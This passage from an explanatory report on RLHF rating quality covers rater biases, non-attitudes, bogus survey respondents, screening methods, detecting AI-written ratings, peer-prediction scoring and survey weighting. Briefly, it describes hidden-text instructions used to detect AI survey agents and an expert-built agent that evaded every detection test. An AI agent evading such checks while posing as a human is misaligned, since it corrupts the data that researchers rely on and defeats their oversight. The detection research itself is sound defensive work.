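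Developers can try to remove the preference from the reward model later, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites research showing that existing techniques often overcorrect and make the model perform worse. The paper uses school mathematics problems, whose correct answers can be short or long. The aim is a reward model that may take length into account but doesn't prefer a wrong answer because of it. A developer can apply the same standard to raters by giving them pairs of answers, one known to be correct and the other wrong, and varying whether the correct one is longer.

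Evidence on confident wording is thinner. Elhassan and colleagues warn that an answer may win because it sounds fluent or confident, and cite earlier research on style biases, including a 2023 paper by Tom Hosking and colleagues. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, notes that visitors may favor longer and more confident answers, but presents this as a risk, not a measured result. The studies of lawyers and clinicians didn't vary tone. A clean test would show raters the same facts in hedged and confident wording, at equal length, then repeat the comparison with an error in both versions.

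### Ratings with no settled opinion behind them

Satisficing explains poor answers from people who could work out a view if they made the effort, but sometimes people don't have one. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers to several of the questions were only weakly related. He concluded that many of them had no real opinion and had answered more or less at random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

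Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some RLHF ratings are non-attitudes too. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They then examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. One participant had rated "Hello" followed by an offer of help at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

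Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes. They had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the 57% doesn't apply to PRISM's ratings as a whole. They also classified cases partly by content, using the term only for content that gives people no plausible basis for a preference, such as a greeting. Their finding that every inconsistent rating of generic content was a non-attitude is therefore close to true by definition.

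They classified another 14 cases as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points, and on another occasion rated the same answer at 54. The answer could reasonably seem either balanced or evasive. If someone prefers an answer in 75% of situations, a developer can train on that as a weak preference. But when the reaction depends on a trivial difference in wording, the model may learn from the wording.

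Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of this in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. They compared each person's ratings of prompts that meant the same thing but were worded differently. The two scores were within 15 points in 70.8% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

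Carelessness is a simpler explanation for many such cases. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently. The 100-point scale may add to the problem. PRISM's participants often rated several answers side by side, so an ordinary greeting could deserve a lower score next to a better one. Asking people to compare two answers directly avoids some of these differences in how they use a scale.

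Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that many RLHF ratings probably reflect stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better than the other. Non-attitudes and constructed preferences matter most for value judgments, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or appropriately supportive. A developer can therefore rely more on a rater's choice between a working program and a broken one than on a choice between two careful answers about abortion.

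Repeating some comparisons gives a rough measure of how often raters choose at random. If some raters pick at random and everyone else always makes the same choice, the random raters will contradict themselves half the time. A developer who finds that 10% of repeated comparisons get a different answer could infer that about 20% of choices are random. The true figure would be lower if some careful raters had changed their minds. However, this test doesn't detect systematic shortcuts, because someone who always picks the longer answer will pick it again when the comparison is repeated.

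### Community Alignment and the answers nobody offers

Even careful raters with firm opinions can only choose among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study led by researchers at Meta, gives the example of a person who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If every answer on the screen is secular, a religious rater has to choose one of them, and the choice will look like an ordinary preference in the data.

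*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this is likely to happen. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples, totaling 15,000 people, in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. One was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model. The researchers had selected the other three to express two opposing values and a balance between them.

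The main analysis used two dimensions from research on values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival, which emphasizes economic and physical security, to self-expression, which emphasizes individual autonomy. An answer scored 1 if it was at the secular or self-expression end, 0.5 if it was balanced and 0 if it was at the other end. A person's position on each dimension was the average score of the answers they chose.

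Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and used another model, GPT-4o, to place the answers on the same dimensions. People's positions varied widely within every country. The models' answers in English fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expression side and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

To get the 41% figure, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score any model received on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. This method favors the models because it includes people whose preferences lie further in the same direction than any model's answers.

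Careless answers could push the 59% figure the other way. Someone who picked at random would average about 0.5 on each dimension and usually count as unmatched. Each person's position also rested on a limited number of choices. With seven choices on a dimension, random picking alone would typically move a person's average about 0.15 from the middle. The survey may therefore have measured the real preferences of some of the 59% poorly.

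A second result doesn't depend on the survey respondents. When a model produced four answers to the same prompt in the usual way, with some randomness in word choice, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time, on average. Raters usually couldn't have chosen either. Raising the randomness didn't reliably help, because the models mostly expressed the same values in different words.

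The remedy is to make the answers in each set differ on purpose. Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write all four answers together and to "represent diverse values", without saying which values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer to 53%.

To test whether this would help training, Zhang and colleagues used PRISM's prompts to try to teach models each of the four values. GPT-4o, in place of human raters, picked the answers that best expressed each value. When the answers came from PRISM's original 21 models, the trained models expressed the value little more than before, beating the untrained versions only about half the time. With deliberately varied answers from a single model, they did so about 70–90% of the time. The experiment shows what a model can learn from the available answers, but real raters would be less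 consistent than a single AI judge.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. These raters came from a data-labeling platform, not YouGov's survey, though the dataset includes subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. They earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. They went through training and attention tests, and reviewers checked their written explanations.

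In each conversation, raters first chose among three deliberately varied answers and one ordinary Llama answer, then continued with prompts of their own. Two thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English, and raters explained 44% of their choices. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions divide on a single prompt.

Four answers take longer to read than two, which gives raters more reason to settle for the first acceptable one. Developers also need to check that the varied answers are similar in length and quality. If the religious reply in a set is always a few sentences shorter, raters who like long answers will appear to prefer secular ones.

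### A design checklist

- Write questions and instructions at an eighth-grade reading level or below, as Eckman and colleagues recommend for surveys. Put definitions in the question itself, because people rarely open links. InstructGPT's rating form had links or pop-up explanations for three of its questions.
- Ask a few people to explain each question in their own words before the launch. Then run a small trial and look at how long people take and how often they choose "don't know".
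- Include unusual cases among the examples in the instructions, since people tend to overlook kinds of items that the examples leave out.
- Ask about accuracy separately from overall preference. If raters can't check a fact, give the question to someone who can.
- Randomize the order of the items and the side on which each answer appears, and keep a record of both.
- Make every response equally quick to give. If one requires an explanation, ask for an explanation of some of the others too.
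- Offer separate options for "equally good", "equally bad" and "I can't judge", because each tells the developer something different. Check whether raters choose them more often for certain topics.
- Let raters judge an item before they see an AI model's suggestion. In Beck's experiment, people who were more skeptical of AI were better at judging labels that they believed an AI had produced.
- Include pairs in which the correct answer is the shorter one, and report how often raters choose it.
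- Repeat a small share of comparisons after a delay, some with the sides reversed and some in slightly different words.
- Read a sample of the answer sets before collecting ratings, and ask people from the target population whether the answer they would want is among them.
- Record how long raters spend on each screen and ask those who rush to slow down. Trap questions can identify people who aren't reading, but in surveys a reminder successfully slowed people down without making them quit. Tell raters about the timing, since Eckman and colleagues warn that collecting such data raises privacy concerns.

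## Detecting careless, false and AI-written answers

Clear questions and sensible pay improve the answers of people who are trying to do a rating task well, but not those of bogus respondents, who only want the payment. Even a few bogus respondents could harm a developer's data, because in surveys their errors usually don't cancel out. The errors do the most damage when the researcher is measuring something rare.

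### Why the errors don't cancel out

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers contain dangerous advice, and a developer asks raters to flag them. Careful raters make up 94% of the pool and flag exactly the right answers. The other 6% are bogus. Half of those flag everything and the other half flag nothing. If everyone judges the same number of answers, the reported rate is:

0.94 × 1% + 0.03 × 100% + 0.03 × 0% = 3.94%

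That is nearly four times the true rate, and about three quarters of the flags come from people who never read the answers. The two kinds of bogus rater are equally common, but their errors don't cancel out because a true rate of 1% can be understated by at most 1 point and overstated by up to 99. If half of the chatbot's answers were dangerous, the errors would cancel out and the reported rate would still be 50%.

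Bogus respondents in real surveys also lean in one direction. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) examined 62,639 interviews from six online sources in the Pew study *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*. They counted people as bogus if they took the survey more than once, said they lived outside the United States, repeatedly wrote answers unrelated to the question, or approved of everything. These respondents made up 4% to 6% of three opt-in samples and 7% of a sample from a crowdwork site, but 1% in two panels that recruit from random samples of home addresses.

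Of the bogus respondents, 78% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of Obamacare, an unusual combination among Americans. This is partly because approving of everything was one of the criteria for being labeled bogus. But when Kennedy and colleagues set aside the respondents who approved of everything, 80% of the people who had taken the survey more than once still approved of Obamacare, compared with about half of the public. Many surveys on these sites are market research, and some respondents seemed to think they were reviewing a product. They answered questions about politics or their own lives with phrases like "Great product".

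Removing the bogus respondents changed the results of some questions more than others. The share who thought the country was heading in the right direction fell by 2 points in the opt-in samples and 4 points in the crowdwork sample. Party affiliation hardly changed, because neither party is the "yes" answer. By the same logic, a rater who habitually answers "yes" would inflate scores for helpfulness or safety, but would do less harm when choosing between two answers shown in random order.

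Bogus respondents also misreport who they are. In the 2020 study, 30% of them said they were Hispanic, compared with 10% of all respondents. That means about 12% of the people who called themselves Hispanic were bogus, three times the share in the study as a whole. Some may have been saying "yes" again, since the survey asked about Hispanic origin in a yes-or-no question. Others may have known that researchers want more young and Hispanic respondents, and claimed to be Hispanic to qualify for more surveys.

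Rater pools also reward people for claiming a degree or a profession. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* discusses a puzzling result in which better-educated respondents seemed more likely to agree with everything. It raises the possibility that the result came from people who lie about rare traits, such as having a postgraduate degree. A vendor that pays doctors more than students gives people a stronger reason to lie than most surveys do.

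Some false identities come from an organized trade. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found social networks where people swap advice on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts offering MTurk worker IDs for sale. Many answers that looked automated came from people in other countries who spoke little English. This evidence concerns surveys, and published counts of false identities in vendors' pools are hard to find.

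### The poll on young adults and the Holocaust

In December 2023 a poll by The Economist and YouGov reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) recounts how the figure made international news. The poll used an opt-in sample and asked about a rare opinion, and bogus respondents often claim to be under 30.

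In January 2024, Pew Research Center asked 5,140 members of its randomly recruited panel the same question in the same words. Only 3% of adults under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group. In an earlier Pew experiment, in 2022, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 and 24% of opt-in respondents who said they were Hispanic claimed to have a license to operate a nuclear submarine, though the true share rounds to zero.

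If 3% of honest respondents agreed with the statement, about 17.5% of the people claiming to be under 30 would have had to agree regardless of what it said to produce a result of 20%. That is only slightly higher than the share who claimed the submarine license, so bogus answers could plausibly account for most of the gap. They explain the difference on abortion less well. The opt-in poll found that 48% of young adults opposed legal abortion in all or most circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's survey. To produce that difference, about a third of the young respondents would have had to give that answer automatically, which suggests that the two samples may have differed in other ways too.

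Pew also criticizes the question, because people who are unsure tend to agree with statements, some respondents may not have understood "is a myth", and others may have answered in anger. A developer who asks raters whether they agree that an answer is harmful risks the same bias toward agreement.

### Pew's test of three screens

The usual checks catch few bogus respondents. Kennedy and colleagues included a question that told people to choose "Silver" if they were paying attention, and 84% of the bogus respondents did so. Someone who wants the payment has good reason to read an obvious test carefully. A check for answering too fast missed 87% of the bogus respondents.

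For the August 2026 report *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer compared three newer methods on one opt-in sample of 11,114 US adults, whom Pew interviewed in November 2024, just after the presidential election. No one was removed from the survey for failing a check, so Mercer could calculate how each method would have affected the results.

The first method used trap questions, where answering "yes" meant claiming something impossible. The survey asked whether respondents used Fizzypress, an invented social media site, and whether they had received payments from a government agency that closed in 1920. It also asked whether they had visited the International Space Station, and 10% said they had. Mercer removed anyone who said "yes" to any of four such questions.

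The second was Sentry, a commercial prescreening service from the survey company CloudResearch. It asks a few questions before the survey begins, looks for pasted text and people who agree with everything, and checks the respondent's device and location. The third method was to ask respondents for their name and home address and look for a match in a commercial voter file, a national database of registered voters.

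| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | Almost no change |
| Average advantage of the option listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Kamala Harris's lead over Donald Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

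Many of the 15 questions were about uncommon characteristics, so hardly anyone could truthfully say "yes" to 10 of them. Trap questions did best on this measure, but they had an advantage because they also remove people for saying "yes" too often. Prescreening had a similar advantage on written answers, since 70% of the people it rejected had failed a written-answer check. The order of the options is a fairer test, and the two methods were nearly equal on it. But prescreening removed more than twice as many people, so it probably rejected many who would have answered properly. Mercer had no direct way to count them.

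Voter-file matching made the sample worse, mainly because honest respondents were less willing to identify themselves. About half of the respondents refused to give a name and address. Only 3% of those who refused said "yes" to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Matching found a record for 73% of the people who gave their details, but 12% of those matched still said "yes" to nearly everything. Some bogus respondents had evidently supplied details that matched a real voter, though the details were perhaps not their own. The method also discarded honest people who weren't registered to vote.

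The last row of the table shows why a developer shouldn't judge a screen by a single result. Trump won by about 2 points, so all three methods moved the estimate further from the truth. Honest respondents in the sample leaned too far toward Harris, and bogus respondents had been hiding this by claiming to have voted for Trump. Removing bogus answers can therefore expose a second error that needs a different remedy. Bogus respondents may name whoever won. In an earlier Pew study, people who said "yes" to almost everything claimed to have voted for Joe Biden in 2020 by margins of 34 to 51 points.

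A vendor could adapt the trap questions cheaply. An application form could list ten professional certificates, one of them fake, and ask which ones the applicant holds. The vendor would have to keep changing the fake certificate, because applicants share advice.

### How much survey work people give to AI

Pew judged that AI had written about 1% of the answers to its open question, but it did so in 2024 and looked only for an obvious AI style. A year later, the political scientist Sean Westwood warned that AI posed a potentially existential threat to online survey research. According to the abstract in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), Westwood built a program that could take surveys by itself, and argued that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a person.

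This showed what was possible, but Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) disputed how far it applied to surveys in practice. They replied that the warning was overstated and confused several different risks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer. A program that completes whole surveys is a different problem from a person who asks a chatbot for help with one question, and researchers have to measure the two separately.

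Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that best told them apart. Two of the five placed instructions in transparent text, which software reads but people don't see. Another set a task that AI can do and people normally can't, and the other two examined typing patterns and browser behavior. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five, but that figure may be slightly too low because the researchers chose the tests partly for their results on the same people.

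On seven survey platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on CloudResearch's MTurk service. Each sample had only 76 to 205 people, so the MTurk figure could easily be 10 points too high or too low. Some people may also have failed because they pasted text or looked things up. But the differences between platforms are too large to be chance, so a developer can't apply one platform's figure to another.

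The researchers also asked experts to build agents that could avoid detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey. A seventh designer, who knew the tests and could practice on them, built an agent that was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes and $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so using it would have lost money. Cost is less of a deterrent in rating work. Raters for the Community Alignment dataset earned at least $28 an hour, while the agent cost about $17 an hour to run.

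*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) measured AI-assisted answers more directly than any earlier study. Its 408 participants, Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least once a week, donated their ChatGPT histories and their records of completed studies. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. The researchers looked for messages sent to ChatGPT while a study was open, and used an AI model to judge whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. On a sample of 100 submissions with such messages, a human reviewer agreed with the model 88% of the time.

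Workers had used ChatGPT in 7,100 submissions, or 1.0%, and the rate had not noticeably risen in three years. Most of the workers (68%) had used it at least once, but 21 people, or 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Judging from the published figures, these 21 people used ChatGPT in only about 1 in 18 of their own submissions.

Three other findings are less reassuring for AI developers. More than half of the assisted submissions included help with a subjective matter, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation. About half included a choice, a rating or another fixed answer, but Prolific's detector covers only open-ended questions. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, almost exactly the same share as for the rest. In 60 cases the study's instructions clearly banned AI, and all 60 workers were paid.

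The 1% figure has several weaknesses. Three quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, and the researchers couldn't see that use, so the true rate may be higher. The study included only regular ChatGPT users, which may have raised the figure. People who rely heavily on AI may have been reluctant to donate their histories, though the workers who agreed to the second donation used ChatGPT about as often as those who declined. The researchers also couldn't see whether anyone submitted ChatGPT's answer. All the data came from one platform, which had the lowest failure rate in the comparison of seven platforms.

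AI use can also be more common on some tasks than an average over thousands of studies suggests. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Copying or pasting doesn't prove that they used a chatbot, but the figure is a reason to check demanding writing tasks separately. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI help on longer and better-paid studies, and many rating tasks are long and well paid.

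The evidence so far suggests that the weakness Westwood described is real, but that few people were exploiting it on the better platforms by early 2026. That could change quickly if agents become cheaper, because the platforms' payment checks would do little to stop them.

### AI use among hired raters

Vendors manage their raters more closely than survey sites manage respondents, but hired raters use AI too. Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Some of these projects involve more than 10,000 people. One contractor said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and regularly lost their jobs for it. Another admitted using it and provided what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the three had worked for the vendor Mercor, which told Cox that its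 contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

The report establishes that the problem exists in at least one large rater pool, but three anonymous accounts can't show how common it is. The number of firings is also a poor measure, because a vendor that checks more closely will fire more people even if AI use stays the same.

AI-written ratings can do harm even when they look sensible. Raters who copy the same chatbot bias the results in one direction, as do raters who always pick the longer answer. The developer then trains its model partly on the chatbot's ratings, believing that they reflect human preferences.

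The contractors' supervisors relied on human judgment to find offenders. An internal document told reviewers not to use AI detection software, which it called unreliable, and to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue." The clues included repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. Most of these clues appear only in written text, so reviewers can't use them to catch someone who copies only a chatbot's choice between two answers. Reviewers in the Community Alignment project had more to inspect because participants also wrote explanations. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 people for failing several checks, including some they suspected of using AI for the explanations.

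A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. Picking the worst answer reverses a careful rater's choice, which distorts the results twice as much as choosing at random. If careful raters prefer an answer 80% of the time, its share falls to 77% when 10% of ratings are random and to 74% when that 10% are reversed.

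### Checking ratings against a known answer

A known-answer item is one for which the developer already has the correct response. The developer mixes several into the ordinary work and counts how often each rater gets them right. For *Play Favorites (2025)*, researchers wrote some chatbot answers that were deliberately bad in a particular way. They removed raters who repeatedly failed to give those answers low scores, and had other people redo the work. Accuracy on these items was over 97% in the finished dataset, but that figure excludes the removed raters, so it doesn't show how careful the original pool was.

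One or two such items aren't enough when each has only two options. Someone who picks at random has a 25% chance of getting two right. If the developer uses ten items and requires at least eight correct answers, only about 5% of random pickers will pass, while a careful rater who is right 95% of the time has about a 99% chance of passing. Requiring all ten would stop nearly every random picker, but would also reject 40% of the careful raters.

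Questions with known answers work better when people aren't told that they are checks. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions (2025)* reports an experiment in which 90 people each compared nine pairs of answers, two of which had known answers. Half of the participants saw a notice on those two saying that they were attention checks, and everyone could earn a bonus for getting both right. Performance on the two checks better predicted how well people did on the other seven pairs when the notice was absent. That fits Pew's experience with the "Silver" question, although the experiment was small and used only comparisons with fairly clear answers.

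A known-answer item is a fair test only if nearly every careful person would answer it the same way, and *Users as Annotators (2025)* points out that preference data often has no true answer. Such an item can show that a rater reads the text, but not whether they think hard about a contested political question. If a developer treats its own opinion as the known answer, it is again screening raters for agreement with its researchers.

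*Play Favorites* offers a partial solution for ratings on a scale. Three experts rated each item in a test set, and the researchers accepted any score between the experts' lowest and highest. This allows reasonable differences, but when the experts disagree widely, a rater can pass by always choosing the middle of the scale.

### Comparing raters with each other

When no answer is known in advance, developers often measure how much each rater agrees with the others. This works well on easy items. If 95% of careful people prefer answer A, two careful raters will agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, while a rater who picks at random will agree with them 50% of the time. After about six comparisons, that difference is twice as large as the typical error from chance.

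On a contested item, careful raters agree with each other only slightly more often than they agree with someone picking at random. If 60% of careful people prefer answer A, two careful raters will agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a careful rater and a random one. The developer would need about 2,500 comparisons to distinguish a careful rater from a random one with the same confidence. A careful person who always sides with the 40% would agree with other careful raters only 40% of the time, and so would look less reliable than someone picking at random.

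Scoring raters by simple agreement also rewards people who all take the same shortcut. When most of a chatbot's answers are harmless, for example, raters can click "harmless" every time and agree perfectly. Peer prediction methods are scoring methods meant to prevent this. One version takes how often two raters' verdicts match on the same answer and subtracts how often they match on two different answers. Raters who always say "harmless" match 100% of the time in both cases, so they score zero. If half of the answers are harmful and careful raters are right 90% of the time, their verdicts will match 82% of the time on the same answer and 50% of the time on different answers, for a score of 32 points.

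Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, explain why this method fails when raters copy their answers from AI. If two raters copy the same chatbot, their answers match 100% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time across different questions. The difference gives them a score of 50 points, so they appear better than the careful raters.

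In their correction, the developer first asks a chatbot for its own verdicts, then compares raters only on answers that the chatbot put in the same category. Raters who copy the chatbot will call every answer in its "harmful" category harmful. They therefore agree as often when looking at different answers as when looking at the same one, and their score drops to zero. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, careful raters will still score about 20 points, because they notice things it missed.

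Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the conditions this method requires on two sets of subjective labels and several language models, and simulated raters who cheat. The method worked against simple cheating, such as copying the chatbot on some items and doing the rest honestly. It is less dependable when the developer and the rater use different chatbots, and it is not guaranteed to work against people who read each item before deciding whether to copy. An honest rater who happened to agree with the chatbot about everything would also score zero. The method treats raters as interchangeable, so a minority with different values can still look like poor workers.

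Liu, Wang and colleagues propose repeating comparisons to check each rater's choices against their own earlier ones. A rater who honestly disagrees with the others passes this test, but one who copies a chatbot may pass too, because the chatbot will often choose the same answer again. A developer therefore needs questions with known answers to check that raters are reading, repeated questions to check that their views are stable, and separate evidence that those views are their own.

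### Deciding whom to remove

Even an accurate test produces many false accusations when cheating is rare. If 1% of 10,000 submissions involve AI, a test that catches all 100 but wrongly flags 2.4% of the rest will flag about 240 honest submissions, and about seven in ten accusations will be wrong.

Looking at each person's work over time is much safer, and Sehgal and colleagues recommend it because so few workers account for most of the AI use. With the same test, an honest rater who completes 200 tasks would get about 5 flags. A rater who uses AI on 6% of them would get about 16, which an honest rater would be very unlikely to get by chance. The developer should still ask for an explanation before acting, because someone who dictates answers or drafts them in another program may set off the test every time.

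Identity checks can stop one person from opening several accounts, but raters may object to them. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe against Outlier, Scale AI's platform for raters, over identity checks and screen monitoring. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale rejects the allegations and that regulators haven't found any wrongdoing. Identity checks may also drive away good raters, since the people who refused to give their names and addresses in Pew's experiment were the better respondents. A vendor should give applicants a short trial task before the identity check, then compare the quality of those who leave at the check with that of those who continue.

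Removing people also changes the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded the most inconsistent raters from two datasets, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A developer should keep the excluded ratings, train or score with and without them, and check what kinds of people were excluded. The new result is probably better if most of them failed questions with clear, known answers. If most of them simply disagreed with the majority on matters of opinion, the developer should restore their ratings.

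## Weighting the ratings and knowing what weights cannot correct

Even after a developer removes careless and false answers, the remaining ratings may come from the wrong mix of people. The developer can weight the ratings to match the target population, as pollsters do with survey answers. Weighting is cheap because it requires no new ratings.

Caughey (2020), in *Target Estimation and Adjustment Weighting for Survey Nonresponse and Sampling Bias*, divides weighting into estimating what the target population looks like and constructing weights that make the sample match it. The first task depends on whose judgment the developer wants. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) weights its survey to match AI users instead of all adults, because AI use rises steeply with education and falls with age. To estimate the industry mix of AI users, it multiplies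 each sector's share of employed people by its rate of AI use. The same ratings can therefore need different weights for a claim about users and a claim about the public.

### Three methods of weighting

Post-stratification starts by dividing the population into cells, such as women under 30 with a degree. Each person's weight is:

weight = cell's share of the population / cell's share of the pool

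In the earlier example, 2% of the first half of the population joined the rater pool, and 0.5% of the second half did. The first half supplied 10,000 of the 12,500 raters, or 80%, so its raters get a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Raters from the second half get 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. In the first half, 70% of raters chose answer X, compared with 40% in the second, so the figure for the whole pool was 64%. After weighting, the two halves count equally and the figure is the correct 55%.

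To train a reward model on weighted ratings, the developer multiplies the penalty for each comparison by the rater's weight. One choice by a rater from the second half then affects the scores as much as four choices by a rater from the first. Unless the developer also divides each rater's weight by the number of comparisons that person made, the busiest raters will still dominate their cells.

Unequal weights reduce precision, because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. The effective sample size is approximately:

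(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

This is the same calculation as the effective number of raters, K, with weights in place of workloads. In the example, it gives 12,500² / 19,531 = 8,000, or 64% of the actual pool.

The loss can be much larger. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population but only 50 of 10,000 raters. Each of the 50 would get a weight of 20, and the effective sample size would fall to about 3,550. Researchers often trim extreme weights to avoid this. Limiting the weight to 5 would raise the effective sample size to about 9,100, but the group would then count for less than 3% of the total instead of 10%. Recruiting more people from the group would avoid the choice between bias and imprecision.

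Post-stratification also requires the population share of every cell. Two sexes, six age groups, four levels of education, five ethnic groups and four regions make 960 cells, and many would contain hardly any raters. Raking, the most common method in public polling, requires only the population totals for each characteristic.

Suppose a pool has 500 younger graduates, 200 younger non-graduates, 200 older graduates and 100 older non-graduates. The target population is half younger and half older, and 35% of its members are graduates. Raking first adjusts the weights so that each age group counts for half, which leaves graduates at 69%. It then reduces graduates to 35%, which lowers the younger share to 48%. A second adjustment for age restores the 50% and leaves graduates at 35.1%. Raking repeats these steps until both the age and graduate shares match the population.

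Raking matches the totals for age and for education, but it doesn't guarantee the right share for each combination of the two. Older non-graduates end up as about 34% of this weighted pool, but the same totals would fit a population in which they were anywhere from 15% to 50%. An error in their share matters if older non-graduates have tastes that the separate effects of age and education don't predict.

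Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) handles small cells differently. The researcher fits a statistical model that predicts people's answers from their characteristics, then uses it to estimate the answer in every cell, including cells with few or no respondents. The researcher then averages these estimates, weighting each cell by its share of the population.

The multilevel part lets small cells borrow information from similar ones. In simplified form, the estimate for a cell with n raters is:

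(n × the cell's own average + k × the model's prediction) / (n + k)

The value of k is large when few cells differ much from the model's predictions. Suppose k is 16 and the model predicts that 55% of a cell prefers X. If all four raters in the cell prefer X, the estimate is (4 × 100% + 16 × 55%) / 20 = 64%. If the cell has 400 raters and 70% of them prefer X, the estimate is 69%, because the larger sample outweighs the prediction.

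MRP needs a separate model for each question, so it suits an election poll better than a long questionnaire. A developer could do something similar in RLHF by giving the reward model each rater's characteristics and then averaging its predicted scores over the target population.

### The assumption behind every method

All three methods assume that, within each cell, the people who joined answer like the people who did not join would. In terms of the selection bias formula, joining must be unrelated to preference within each cell.

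Cornesse, Blom and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Conceptual Approaches and Empirical Evidence*, point out that surveys based on random samples need this assumption too. Probability theory supports it for a random sample, but for an opt-in sample it rests on the researcher's untested beliefs about how the people who joined differ from everyone else. Companies that supply opt-in samples often keep their recruitment methods secret, which makes it hard to know which characteristics to include.

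Suppose that, in each half of the population, the share preferring X is 10 points higher among people who join as raters than in the half as a whole. This could happen if X is the longer answer and people who enjoy rating also enjoy reading. Now 80% of raters from the first half and 50% of those from the second prefer X. The unweighted figure is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%, and the weighted figure is 65%. The true figure is still 55%, so weighting removes 9 of the 19 points of error.

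The developer would see no sign of the remaining error. With an effective sample size of 8,000, the usual margin of error would be about 1 point. A reward model trained on the weighted ratings would score X 0.62 higher than the other answer. The difference would be 1.05 without weights and 0.20 if the model reflected the whole population.

A difference of 10 points would arise if people who prefer X were 1.7 times as likely as others to join in the first half and 1.5 times as likely in the second. These ratios aren't extreme. In the *Literary Digest* poll, Landon's supporters were about 1.7 times as likely as Roosevelt's to return their ballots.

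Weighting can make a result worse. If support for X were 10 points lower among the raters who joined than in their half of the population, the unweighted figure would be 54%, because the two errors would almost cancel out. Weighting would remove only one of them and produce 45%. *Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling* (Mercer, 2017) cites a comparison of 17 online samples in which weighting increased the error in 12.

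Mercer lists three conditions for avoiding selection bias. The researcher must have measured everything that affects both who joins and how they answer. The sample must include at least some of every kind of person whose answers are distinctive. The mix of people in the sample must also match the mix in the population, and weights can bring about only this third condition.

### Pew's tests of weighting

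Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, measured how much weighting helps. They collected over 30,000 interviews from three opt-in vendors in 2016 and compared the results with 24 benchmarks from federal surveys.

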